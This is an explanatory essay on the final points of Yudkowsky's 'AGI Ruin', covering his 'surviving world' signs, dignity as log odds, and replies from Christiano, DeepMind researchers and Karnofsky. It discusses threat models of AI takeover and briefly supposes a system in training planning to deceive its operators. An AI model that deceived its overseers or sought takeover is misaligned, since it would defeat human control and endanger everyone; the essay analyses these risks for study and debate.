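# "Not what a surviving world looks like": the closing verdict of Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin"

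## What the final points of "AGI Ruin" say

*AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* is an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in June 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence (AI). In 43 numbered points, he explains why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone on Earth. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, and by his own count had spent twenty-one years on the problem when he wrote the essay.

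Section A (points 1 to 9) covers the danger itself and why nobody can put off dealing with it. Section B (points 10 to 36) covers the technical obstacles to alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Section C (points 37 to 43) covers the researchers who work on alignment, the organisations that build AI, and what humanity has done to prepare. In point 43, Yudkowsky concludes that the present situation is "not what a surviving world looks like". A surviving world is a possible course of history in which humanity lives through the arrival of AGI. Its opposite is a dying world, which Yudkowsky calls a "non-surviving world" in point 42. The researcher Paul Christiano replied at length on 19 June 2022, and members of DeepMind's alignment team did so that August.

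Yudkowsky's standard for survival is low. In the preamble he counts alignment as solved if anybody at all is left alive, and he would accept an AGI that carried out some decisive engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He also thinks the problem can be solved. He estimates that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple methods that turned out to work, people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. He complains that the field is not on course to find those methods in time. His verdict is therefore about humanity's current course, and a change of course could in principle overturn it.

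### Alignment on the first critical try

The verdict depends on one technical premise, point 3 of *AGI Ruin*. Researchers can study AI systems that are too weak to kill everyone, and can correct whatever goes wrong with them. At some level of capability, an unaligned system could kill everyone, and the first time anyone operates a system at that level is the "first critical try". The alignment method that worked on weaker systems then has to work in untested conditions, and if it fails, nobody will be left to find the mistake. Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having to succeed on that first try. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would sort the good ideas from the bad within a century. Point 4 adds a time limit. He supposes that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, so a careful developer cannot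 simply wait.

The premise is older than the essay. In *So Far: Unfriendly AI Edition* (2016), a reply to the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky compared aligning a superhuman AI to sending a probe to Neptune. Engineers may be able to send the probe a software patch, but only while its antenna still works. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, gives a real example. In November 1982, NASA sent its Viking 1 lander on Mars an update to protect the battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky concludes that a repair mechanism makes a single try less dangerous but doesn't turn it into many tries, because the fault may be in the repair mechanism itself. He adds that a safe test differs from the real situation because it is safe. Lending somebody ten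 dollars is a poor way to learn whether to trust them with a billion, since a thief can tell that only the larger sum is worth stealing.

Having only one try is not alarming in itself, though. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, points out that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a first critical try, since the water could be poisoned, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People also get some hard things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, which they practised for in conditions that were less dangerous but similar enough to learn from. Carlsmith notes that the usual version of the premise assumes a single AI able to take over the world alone. He thinks developers should try to prevent that by keeping power spread out, but he is less hopeful about preventing a group of AI systems from being able to do it together.

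The two sides disagree, then, about how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems will still hold for stronger ones. One reader complained in the comments on *Irretrievability* that the disagreement is about a quantity the essay does not specify. That seems right. Viking 1 and Yudkowsky's other examples show that careful testing can fail even in a mature branch of engineering, but they don't show how often it would fail in AI. Lawfare's review of his 2025 book likewise lists the difficulty of alignment among the questions the book leaves open.

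If Yudkowsky is right about the premise and about how little carries over, people cannot rely on trial and error to reach the solution and have to prepare it beforehand. Preparation on that scale involves plans, staff and habits of criticism, which an observer can look for before any dangerous system exists. In Section C, Yudkowsky reports what he found when he looked for them, and he bases his verdict on civilization on it.

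### The field, its people and the missing plan

Point 37 describes how a young scientist or entrepreneur optimistically takes on a hard problem, ignores the veterans, fails, and becomes a veteran. Some fields are too new to have veterans. Yudkowsky's example is the 1956 Dartmouth summer project on AI, whose organisers hoped that a chosen group of scientists could, in one summer, make a significant advance in getting machines to use language or improve themselves. Such optimism usually does little harm, but if the first serious failure kills everyone, there will be no veterans. Yudkowsky's remedy is to apply the rule of probability that people who can predict which way the evidence will move their opinion should move it now. Researchers who can foresee that they will meet unexpected difficulties should therefore already be as pessimistic as veterans.

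In point 38, Yudkowsky says that the field of AI safety is not "remotely productive" on the lethal problems. He argues that those problems are out of reach, so the people who enter the field anyway are mostly those who choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. He adds that the field cannot tell real progress from the appearance of it, and that another billion dollars would buy mostly noise. He names no papers or research programmes in this passage, which makes it hard to check. Rob Bensinger of MIRI was more specific in the comments to another of Yudkowsky's essays that spring. He wrote that nearly all full-time alignment researchers start from hopeful assumptions, for instance that the first powerful systems will be safe by default, and that their work is of no use if the assumptions are false. He was as critical of his own institute, writing that Yudkowsky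 and his colleague Nate Soares felt that their past research had failed, or was at least progressing too slowly to matter before AGI arrived.

Points 39 and 40 consider whether better people could do the work. Yudkowsky says in point 39 that he saw the difficulties without anyone having to persuade him, and that he does not know how to teach this ability. He suspects it is connected to "security mindset", the habit among computer-security specialists of asking how a system could fail. In point 40 he argues that paying celebrated scientists $5 million each would not help much, because they earned their fame in fields where people quickly learn from results who is right, and alignment is not such a field. He also thinks the funders could not tell good work from bad unless he supervised them closely. He concedes that highly talented people, especially those in their twenties who have done the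 reading, have better odds than a random stranger. He has somewhat more hope for giving large rewards for good work after the fact and speculative grants to people who might produce it.

In point 41, the most personal, Yudkowsky writes that a core alignment researcher is someone who could have written the list unprompted, and that nobody else had written it. He concludes that humanity has only one person who can, himself, and says that his health is failing and that he tried hard to find a replacement. Here he first uses the phrase about what surviving worlds look like. His inference that nobody else could have written the list is weak. He allows that others may have had the knowledge but not the ability to write it up, although he doubts it. Other researchers may also have thought the analysis wrong and so had no reason to write it. He grants that some of the analysis must be mistaken, "though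 not necessarily in a hopeful direction".

According to point 42, a surviving world would by now have had a written, public plan for several decades. Yudkowsky writes that most organisations in our world have no plan, that a few produce a pretend one for appearances, and that he can immediately see the holes in every candidate. Anyone can check whether a written plan exists, but a verdict on its quality depends on who is judging and what they expect to happen. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *AGI Ruin* observed that many researchers expect AI to advance gradually, with smaller disasters along the way, and so think about overseeing each generation of systems better. Yudkowsky looks for a plan to use the first powerful AGI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, which researchers may lack because they do not expect to need it.

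### The signs of a surviving world

Point 43 gathers the contrast into a description of the worlds that live. Together with points 41 and 42 it yields six signs, all of which Yudkowsky finds missing from ours:

1. Humanity has a written, public plan for surviving AGI, and made it decades ahead.
2. Key people look for flaws in their own plans, and do not leave that job to their critics.
3. Work on the lethal problems started early.
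4. Top talent moved into alignment: half of the people who would have gone into string theory, a branch of theoretical physics, went there instead and made real progress.
5. Anyone who warns of a danger to the whole planet gets a serious answer, either a plan for solving the problem or a reason why it should not arise.
6. The work of pointing out lethal problems does not depend on one exhausted person.

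Some of the signs are easier to confirm than others. Published plans and career choices leave records. Self-criticism inside an organisation is harder to observe, and outsiders have no agreed way to recognise "real progress", which is the difficulty raised in point 38. Yudkowsky does not derive the figure of one half, which is probably best read as an indication of scale. He also describes what failing the fifth sign looks like: people shrug uncomfortably and reply that nobody can be sure and everyone must wait for experiments. Under the first-critical-try premise, the decisive experiment would be the event that kills everyone.

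Yudkowsky writes at the end that many of the better worlds "will die anyways", but with more dignity, by which he means roughly that they will have improved their odds. He was blunter in the earlier *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, when somebody asked whether his outlook was due mainly to technical or to social difficulties. He replied that it was due to technical ones, and that even in a vastly improved social situation everybody would still die, because a handful of cooperating projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI soon afterwards.

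The signs are best read as nearly necessary for survival but well short of sufficient. Point 43 makes no exceptions, since the worlds that survive "have plans". But point 41 leaves room for what Yudkowsky calls a positive model violation, or miracle, in which reality turns out easier than one's best model predicts. In 2016 he had described several such possibilities, of which better conduct was only one. He told Caplan that if AGI did not end in disaster, then people must have sharply changed how they talked and acted about it, or alignment must have been far easier than it looked, or methods for weaker systems must have carried over surprisingly well, or an intelligent AI must have turned out moral of its own accord.

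They also describe a civilization, and cover little about the project that would build the AGI. Yudkowsky covered that in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in November 2017 and MIRI released on 30 May 2022, days before the list. It opens with Luigi Cadorna, the Italian general who in Yudkowsky's telling lost hundreds of thousands of men to frontal assaults because he was slow to give up an obsolete playbook. In the comments, Bensinger explained "operationally adequate" by quoting a MIRI strategy summary from 2017. Such a project has strong security, keeps its research results private, and has trustworthy leaders committed to the common good. It also has security mindset, enough resources, a heavy priority on alignment work, and a long enough lead over its rivals to spend time on safety. MIRI knew of no project that met all these conditions, though it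 saw ways in which one might. The secrecy is compatible with the public plan of point 42, since a world could publish its strategy for surviving AGI without publishing how to build one.

### The edited version of 2025

MIRI also hosts an edited version of the essay, signed by Yudkowsky and last updated on 21 May 2025. Its new opening describes the lethal danger of AGI as a fairly commonly accepted view and cites a statement on extinction risk that hundreds of scientists endorsed. In 2022, Yudkowsky had written that people outside his circles were only starting to notice the danger. He now writes that many of the technical reasons for it are poorly understood even among the researchers who are raising the alarm. Despite the wider alarm, the edited version keeps the verdict word for word.

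Section C is much shorter, and its points are no longer numbered. Points 37 and 39 to 42 are gone, as is the remark about "one tired guy with health problems". Most of point 38 survives, but its claim that researchers avoid harder problems where they will fail is slightly softened to "they're likely to fail". The second to fifth signs remain. The first is reduced to the statement that surviving worlds have plans, because the requirements that the plan be written, public and decades old were all in point 42. The sixth is gone, and the case no longer relies on Yudkowsky's own position in the field.

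In their place, the edited version compares AGI development to bridge-building. Yudkowsky writes that no one trying to build AGI looks for technical faults as diligently as engineers double-check an ordinary bridge. He says there is some discussion of who should control the bridge, but none of how strong the steel has to be. The comparison bears directly on the second sign, and it is easier to test than the claim that nobody else could have written the list. But Yudkowsky wrote the passage for Caplan in March 2016, and the 2025 text repeats it almost unchanged, with no example from any AI company in the nine years between.

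## Dying with dignity and its picture of surviving worlds

Yudkowsky ended *AGI Ruin* by predicting that better worlds than ours would die "with more dignity than this", echoing a phrase many of his readers already knew. Two months earlier, on 1 April 2022, he had posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that since survival was out of reach, people should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

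He illustrated this by imagining how the end might come. Chris Olah, who studies what goes on inside neural networks, might at best enable somebody at DeepMind to warn that a system in training was possibly planning to deceive its operators. The managers would ask what to do, learn that nobody knew how to build a system that wouldn't plan to deceive them, and carry on because the warning was uncertain and other projects were close behind. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Yudkowsky still thought some of these endings were better than others. A species would die with very little dignity if it walked into the danger without noticing, with more if somebody gave a warning, and with more still if the leading companies stopped or tried an alignment scheme with a 0.1% chance of working.

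The date left readers unsure how much of this he meant. In Q6 of the questions and answers that end the post, an imagined reader asks whether it is all an April Fools' joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky replies, before calling it a preview of what he might need to say later. Rob Bensinger then explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares endorsed, that the jokes were the title and the answer to Q6. The rest stated Yudkowsky's real views, though not everyone at MIRI shared them. In a survey Bensinger had run a year before, five MIRI researchers put the existential risk from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Yudkowsky had already used the phrase in the *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, from September 2021, where he suggested that people could get ready for a miracle by trying to "die with more dignity on the mainline", meaning the course of events he thought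 most likely.

### Dignity as log odds

Yudkowsky gives dignity a unit of measurement, humanity's log odds of survival. If the chance of survival is *p*, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of that number. In base 2, adding one bit doubles the odds. The effect on the chance itself depends on where it started:

| Chance before | Odds before | Bits added | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
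|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 1 | about 2% | 1 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 | about 67% | 17 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 10 | about 51% | 51 |

This explains his remark that a project which doubles the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%" earns one bit of dignity. Doubling a chance of one in a million gives two in a million, and both round to 0%. The remark makes sense only if the chance is above zero, because doubling zero gives zero. Bensinger confirmed that Yudkowsky did not mean the zero literally.

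Measured in bits, a rise from one in a million to two in a million is as large as a rise from 50% to 67%. Somebody who thinks in percentages has little reason to care about the first rise, or to prefer a project that achieves it to one that achieves nothing. Bits also add up, so about twenty would turn a chance of one in a million into an even one. A person who cannot see any route to survival therefore still has something to work on and a way to compare projects.

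Paul Christiano disagreed with most of the post's empirical claims and disliked most of its words, but he saw a further advantage in measuring progress in log odds. People who disagree about the overall danger can still agree about how much a piece of research helps. In his hypothetical example, he puts the risk of doom at 20% and Yudkowsky puts it at 99%. After a major research breakthrough, Christiano might lower his estimate to 10%, and Yudkowsky might lower his to 98%. The first change is ten times the second in percentage points, but in log odds the changes are about 1.2 bits and 1 bit.

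One commenter used an example to show that log odds cannot be the final goal. Suppose one policy gives a 0.5% chance of survival, and another gives either 0.1% or 1%, depending on a coin toss. The second policy is better, since its overall chance is 0.55%. But its average log odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.32%, so a person who maximised expected log odds would choose the first policy and make extinction more likely. Someone replied that dignity is only for short-term decisions, and compared it to betting. A gambler who expects many more bets should refuse to stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling the money, because a loss would leave nothing for later bets. In the long term, according to this reply, the probability of survival is what matters.

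Yudkowsky seems to apply the same distinction to his own life. He writes that he fought hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, and that by 2022 he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard. His work might have been worth as many bits as before, but as the table shows, a bit adds far more percentage points at 50% than at 0.1%.

### Surviving worlds as a guide to action

In Q2, somebody has a clever scheme for saving the world and proposes to act as if it will work, despite strong arguments that it will fail. If those arguments are right, the person reasons, everyone dies anyway, so all the value lies in the possible worlds where the scheme works.

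Yudkowsky answers, "That's not what the surviving worlds look like." He describes people in those worlds who accepted how bad their situation was and kept trying to improve it, until a miracle appeared somewhere and they had the resources and the sanity to use it. He thinks such miracles, or positive model violations, are real but uncommon. When engineers are fundamentally wrong about rocketry, the rocket usually explodes even earlier than they feared, rather than landing on target with half the fuel unspent. If a helpful surprise does come, it is unlikely to be the one a particular scheme needs, but people who have kept an accurate picture of the world can use whichever one arrives.

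He adds that almost everyone who makes one convenient assumption goes on to make more. They meet another unpleasant fact, reason that they are doomed if it is true, and assume it away as well. Three independent assumptions with a 10% chance each would leave a person planning for a world that has a 0.1% chance of being real. Yudkowsky says that if the argument for betting everything on an improbable assumption worked, a person could use it only once. He also thinks that an untested scheme that seems to him certain to work might have a 50% chance in practice, and that one that seems to have a 40% chance has none.

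Yudkowsky applies the same picture to honesty in later answers. One imagined questioner wants to exaggerate how much hope there is, to keep people calm and donors generous. He objects that nobody would believe the liars when a real opportunity came and people had to coordinate quickly. He thinks that in the last surviving worlds with any significant probability, people survived partly because they talked about the danger despite the risk of causing panic.

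The argument about piling up assumptions is sound. His description of the surviving worlds is less secure, because a world could also survive if somebody's unlikely scheme happened to work. He can neglect those cases only because he steeply discounts the chances of such schemes. He supports the discount by comparing alignment to rocket prototyping and computer security, but gives no figures for how often ambitious schemes in such fields succeed.

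### Playing to your outs

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on reducing the risk from AI, accepted that humanity was very probably doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but he found the phrase "dying with dignity" demotivating. When he searched for it online, the first results were about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. The phrase made him think of somebody peaceful who has stopped fighting.

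Ladish's alternative comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which an "out" is a draw that would let a losing player win. A player who is far behind and tries to limit the damage will almost always lose. It is better to work out which draws could still win and prepare for one, knowing that it probably won't come. Ladish considered this the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a different mindset. He also made a distinction that Yudkowsky's answer to Q2 lacks. Any workable plan will probably need several things to go right, and he thinks it reasonable to work on one of them even if the others look unlikely, without believing that they will happen.

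Yudkowsky had anticipated part of the complaint. In Q1, the questioner asks whether dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless battle. "Don't be ridiculous," Yudkowsky replies, and asks how that would increase the log odds of survival. He adds that someone who fights a little longer dies with a little more dignity. This settles what he meant, but Ladish had acknowledged the technical definition and thought the ordinary meaning would overpower it.

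The evidence on that point is anecdotal and mixed. One reader of the April post wrote that it had helped convince them to try to solve alignment, and another wrote that they were going drinking. Ladish reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost some motivation because Yudkowsky constantly said that every plan would fail. The phrase did catch on among people who remained active. After Yudkowsky's 2025 book became a bestseller, Samin told the LessWrong readers who had helped that they had "earned a huge amount of dignity points" (*Mikhail Samin's Shortform*).

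Ladish's phrase has a weakness too, as commenters on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* soon pointed out. A Magic player can often identify every out, but nobody can list all the ways AGI might turn out well. People who play to the outs they know may ruin others they never noticed. For instance, a reckless plan to delay AI looks rational to anyone who assumes there is no other hope. Ladish replied that he knew of no outs at the time and was working on things an out might require. He was very confident that Yudkowsky's framing was counterproductive for him personally, but much less confident that his own framing would suit people in general.

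Another commenter defended dignity as a practical test. When two plans both seem to have a 0% chance of success, one can still look more dignified, and this may be easier to judge than a tiny difference in probability. But the test is useful only if the plans that look dignified also raise the odds, and no one has a way to check that.

### Two pictures of a surviving world

In April, the people in Yudkowsky's surviving worlds faced "impossible chances" and needed a miracle. The surviving worlds he describes in June, in *AGI Ruin*, are much better organised. They have had a written plan for decades, and much of their best scientific talent has moved into alignment. By April he had already noticed that humanity had no written plan. He described its unwritten plan as walking straight into the blades of a helicopter, and then wondered whether there was a plan at all.

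The two pictures are compatible because they describe different sets of worlds. In April, Yudkowsky asked how people behave in the few futures still open to us that end well. In June, he considered every world that might face AGI and asked whether ours resembles the ones that survive.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 worlds prepare for decades and half of those survive, while 1% of the other 900 do. That gives 50 prepared survivors and 9 unprepared ones, so about 85% of surviving worlds had a plan, as the June picture suggests. A world without a plan has a 1% chance of survival. People there who want to know how to behave should look at the 9 unprepared survivors, and the April picture could be accurate for all of them.

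The result depends heavily on the 1% figure. If 30% of unprepared worlds survived, they would make up 270 of the 320 survivors, and the lack of a plan would be only weak evidence that a world was doomed. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, later wrote about this kind of survival in "Success without dignity". The April picture does not help settle the figure, because it describes how people in the surviving futures behave but not how many such futures there are. Yudkowsky had other, mostly technical, reasons for thinking them very rare.

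The pictures also differ in whether people could act on them. Nobody in 2022 could give humanity a plan that dated from the 1990s, so that part of the June description could serve only as evidence about the odds. People could still follow the April advice to stop deceiving themselves about their own schemes. That advice is close to one of the signs in point 43, that key people look for the flaws in their own plans.

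Yudkowsky combines the technical and ordinary senses of dignity in the last lines of *AGI Ruin*, which he kept in the 2025 version. In the technical sense, the better worlds that perish die with more dignity because their odds of survival were better beforehand. A world with a 30% chance of survival and a world with a 0.1% chance will both probably perish, but the first is nearly nine bits ahead. The lines also use the ordinary sense. In April 2022 he had written that it was sad that Earth could not be "one of the more dignified planets", which identify the real difficulties and then assign thousands of brilliant young people to them. On Earth, he complained, those people go into theoretical physics.

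## Arguments and survey answers on whether survival requires a plan

Point 43 of *AGI Ruin* is an argument from evidence. Yudkowsky gives no rule for how much each missing sign should count, but probability theory has one. A missing sign lowers the odds of survival only as far as its absence is rarer in surviving worlds than in dying ones:

odds of survival after noticing that a sign is missing = odds before × (share of surviving worlds that lack it ÷ share of dying worlds that lack it)

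Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 500 surviving worlds and 500 dying ones, and that 10% of the survivors and 90% of the dying worlds lack a written plan. Then 50 surviving worlds and 450 dying ones have no plan, so people in a world without one should put their chance of survival at 50 in 500, or 10%. But if 60% of the survivors lack a plan, there are 300 of them against the same 450, and the chance falls only to 40%. The absence of a plan lowers the log odds of survival by about 3.2 bits in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

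The estimated chance of survival depends most on the share of surviving worlds that lack a plan. Cutting that share from 10% to 1% lowers the estimate from 10% to about 1%, while raising the share of dying worlds without a plan from 90% to 100% lowers it only to 9%. The estimate also depends on the starting point, since somebody who began at 90% would still be at 50% after applying the original shares.

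Nobody has observed a surviving world, so any estimate of the share that had a plan has to come from a theory of what survival takes. Someone who thinks alignment is too hard to improvise will expect nearly every surviving world to have prepared, while someone who thinks it may be easy will expect many to have survived without a plan. Much of the verdict's force therefore comes from Yudkowsky's existing view of how hard alignment is.

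The signs also overlap. Suppose each of the six is three times as likely to be absent in a dying world as in a surviving one. If the signs were independent, the absence of all six would be 729 times as likely in a dying world, and a 50% chance of survival would fall to about 0.1%. If all six were absent for a single reason, their absence would be only three times as likely, and the chance would fall to 25%. The second calculation is probably closer to the truth, because a civilization that doesn't believe in a danger will not start early, write a plan or move its physicists into the field. Self-criticism is the sign most likely to be absent for a separate reason.

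### Christiano's agreements and his objection

In disagreement 26 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) writes that he doesn't think surviving worlds have the kind of plan Yudkowsky is looking for. Christiano adds that Yudkowsky seems to have no clear or accurate picture of what successful plans look like, and sees no reason to defer to him about it. He gives no example of a successful plan and no argument, having warned that he would state most of his disagreements without one.

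Yet he accepts much of the bleak description. He thinks the world might well respond in a totally unproductive way even if everyone agreed that AI was dangerous. He says many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, and relatively few researchers work effectively on the problems that matter most. Deciding not to build powerful AI would take a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were unambiguous. In 2019 he thought humanity was about as likely as not to meet a new challenge of this size, and the response to COVID-19 made him less confident. He also agrees that no current plan is especially likely to work without a lot of revision, and that a clearer plan made further ahead would leave people much better prepared if the problem proves severe and arrives quickly.

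Christiano grants that several of the signs are missing but still rejects the verdict. In the discussion of his post, he put the risk of losing control to AI at around 20%. He can hold both views only if he thinks unprepared worlds survive fairly often, and his other disagreements with Yudkowsky explain why he might.

Christiano's main disagreement concerns experiments. He accepts the premise of the first critical try, but thinks people can learn a great deal beforehand from trial and error on weaker systems. He worries that developers will be able to build AGI without first solving alignment, which he thinks makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one less. In disagreement 11 he complains that Yudkowsky judges the difficulty of alignment largely from his own experience of working on it. He argues that society has spent very little effort on the problem, and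 that MIRI's failures are weak evidence because it would probably also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. He concludes that people mostly don't know how hard alignment is. In disagreement 21 he adds that there are several separate hopes, any of which might be enough, and that much of the probability of survival comes from worlds where the problem is easier.

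Disagreement 11 weakens the case for Yudkowsky's confidence more than it supports any particular alternative. If the difficulty is unknown, so is the share of surviving worlds that never had a plan, and an estimate of 60% needs as much defence as one of 10%.

Christiano also rejects the inference in point 41 that people who could not have written the list are unlikely to contribute. He thinks the essay mostly collects points people had already made, and that other researchers had no particular reason to prioritize writing it. He compares the essay with a report from his own Alignment Research Center on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. He says the report describes at least ten difficulties as serious as the twenty or so technical ones in *AGI Ruin*, and that about half of the ten overlap with Yudkowsky's. One commenter had privately written a list of objections to *AGI Ruin* and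 found that many of them matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would do this privately, and urged people who disagreed with him to say so in public.

Another commenter quoted points 42 and 43, asked Christiano what plan he thought humanity had, and said that a written, public one would be reassuring. Two of the answers are more informative than disagreement 26 itself. One was that the dispute is about how much detail a plan needs. The Wright brothers' plan for flight worked, though it would not have met Yudkowsky's standard. The other was that most worlds lack a plan of his kind, "surviving or not". If that is true, and the share is about the same among surviving and doomed worlds, the absence of a plan is hardly evidence of whether a world will survive. The person who gave this answer agreed that the best worlds would have many very good plans, and would probably escape doom even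 if alignment were impossible in principle, presumably because they would find this out and not build AGI.

The Wright brothers could crash a glider, repair it and try again. Christiano concedes in agreement 9 that people usually solve technical problems by this kind of trial and error. He also concedes that alignment will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning, at least for some of the highest-level questions. The example therefore supports his side only if researchers can make most of their mistakes with systems too weak to kill everyone.

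### What eight DeepMind researchers thought

In August 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team published their ratings of every point in the list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. They answered anonymously and spoke for themselves, not the company. The table shows their responses to the points that support the verdict, which are given in the survey's shortened wording.

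| Point, as summarised | Overall response | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| 37. People are optimistic until they meet hard evidence of difficulty | Not singled out | One mostly disagreed, citing drug regulators and overprotective parents as signs that humanity is risk-averse |
| 38. The field is not productive on the lethal problems | Among the most disputed | Two could not judge, since it depends on where the field's boundaries lie |
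| 39. Yudkowsky cannot train others to notice lethal difficulties | Among the most rejected | One objected that in no research field does progress require somebody to think of all the arguments alone |
| 40. Hiring geniuses will not solve alignment | Not singled out | One was unsure and asked what anyone had tried |
| 41. A core researcher must be able to write the list | Among the most disputed | One claimed to have often written down the arguments on it that they accepted |
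| 42. Surviving worlds probably have a plan by now | Among the most rejected | One thought that either a plan exists or many surviving worlds have none |
| 43. Too few people have noticed or understood the risks | Among the most disputed | One mostly agreed; another said that anyone with a lower estimate of doom has to disagree |

The team rejected point 42 even though its members largely agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and that some problems will first appear only in dangerous conditions. They also rejected the claim in point 6 that survival requires a "pivotal act", a decisive step that stops anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. Several thought that people could end the period of greatest danger more gradually, such as through regulation or better alignment methods, and one thought cooperation between Western AI laboratories might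 be enough. These views may also be why they saw no need for a plan.

The result for point 43 is harder to interpret. The survey summarized the point as unawareness of the risks, which leaves out the description of surviving worlds, and some respondents rated the summaries while others went back to the original. The person who mostly agreed, "especially on understanding", seems to have been responding to the summary. The person who mentioned estimates of doom seems to have been responding to Yudkowsky's verdict, and added that it contained no real argument to answer. That is a little harsh, since point 43 does list signs, but it fits the reconstruction above, in which how much the signs prove depends on what a person already believes about the danger.

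The team acknowledged another flaw, which was that people often agreed with a statement but not with what it implied for the risk, and the survey had only one rating for both. The sample was also small, came from a single company that builds AI, and was not independent of Christiano, whose disagreements some respondents cited by number. The survey is good evidence that informed researchers who feared AI could still reject the need for a plan, but it is a poor guide to how common that opinion was.

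The organiser later wrote that the team's opinions had probably stayed the same or shifted somewhat towards disagreement with Yudkowsky, but no repeat survey had been done to check. By then the team was working on basically all the implications it had drawn for its research, such as monitoring what models can do. Progress on governance had made the organiser somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation. No other group seems to have run the survey, although a few people asked for the template. The organiser thought a version that rated agreement and implications separately would be especially interesting.

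### Success without preparation

In 2023 Karnofsky estimated the chance of survival in an unprepared world. He imagined that the communities and research fields concerned with misaligned AI stopped growing and had no surprising insights, and he still put humanity's chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10%. That estimate allows for a nearly 90% chance of disaster, but it is far above the near-zero chance of survival that Yudkowsky had in mind.

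His scenario has two stages. Developers first have to make systems of roughly human ability safe, which he thinks could be anything from trivial to extremely hard. Companies might manage it with measures they have commercial reasons to adopt anyway, such as training AI systems to find faults in other AI systems, or trying to provoke bad behaviour during training. Safe systems could then outnumber unsafe ones. In the second stage, the safe systems would help people do alignment research, persuade governments with clear demonstrations of danger, or repair the security holes that a hostile AI would exploit. This scenario requires alignment to be fairly easy at human level, but doesn't require a decades-old plan.

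Karnofsky considers three objections. AI systems might quickly become much more powerful than their supervisors, ambitious and misaligned aims might come with human-level ability, and attackers might have such an advantage that a few unsafe systems would be enough to cause a catastrophe. He thinks each is less than 50% likely. If each objection independently had a 49% chance of being right, and any one would be fatal to the scenario, the scenario would have about a 13% chance of escaping all three. His estimates can therefore support his 10% figure, but they would not justify much confidence.

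He also thinks most successful ventures in history looked like "dumpster fires" from close up, citing examples such as the eradication of smallpox and the absence of any nuclear detonation outside tests since 1945. He compares society's defences to a mosquito net with gaping holes, which may still keep a person from catching malaria. If he is right about successful ventures, a large share of surviving worlds could look incompetent, and looking incompetent would be weak evidence of doom.

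The best answer to him is that these problems allowed repeated tries. Health workers who failed to contain smallpox in one district could learn from the failure and try again. Nuclear weapons support his argument better, because a full-scale war might have been impossible to recover from and nobody could practise for it. Even so, a single accidental detonation would have left most of humanity alive to tighten the controls. His own scenario partly answers the objection, since systems of about human ability would give people something to practise on. How much that practice would be worth again depends on what carries over to stronger systems.

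In 2026, a LessWrong contributor argued more generally that visible competence is a poor guide to outcomes, comparing attempts to make AI go well to poker. A strong professional's edge over a merely competent player is about 5% of the money wagered. Luck outweighs that edge for roughly the first hundred thousand hands, and humanity gets only one. The contributor also cited the brilliant young analysts Robert McNamara brought into the Pentagon, who reasoned carefully about Vietnam and saw their measurements improve but still lost the war.

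If this is right, how competent or incompetent humanity appears is weak evidence about its prospects. But the poker figure compares an expert with a player who already has the basics. The same contributor points out that most of the skill in poker is basic competence, and that folding weak hands and betting on strong ones recovers most of what a reckless player loses. Yudkowsky's complaint is that humanity lacks the basics. On that reading, the comparison gives him some support, since the gap between reckless and competent play is larger than the gap between competent and expert play.

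### Four routes and what each requires

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity could survive. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if one of these premises is false, and the philosophers describe four main ways this could happen.

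| Route | How humanity survives | What it requires of people |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Very little |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research that would make AI so powerful | Agreement about the danger and coordination among rivals |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | Working alignment methods, unless such goals arise without them |
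| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems that aim to destroy humanity | Near-perfect detection and shutdown over a very long time |

Only a technical plateau clearly needs no plan, and the philosophers doubt that one will last. Oversight needs the most preparation, because small risks add up and each new capability may exceed the existing safeguards for a while. A ban or alignment might come about with or without a plan. Governments might adopt a ban after sober reflection or after a frightening accident, and after an accident its drafters might have no earlier plan to draw on. Alignment in the sense used here doesn't require AI systems to share human values. Lasting indifference would be enough, and developers might achieve it through careful work or luck.

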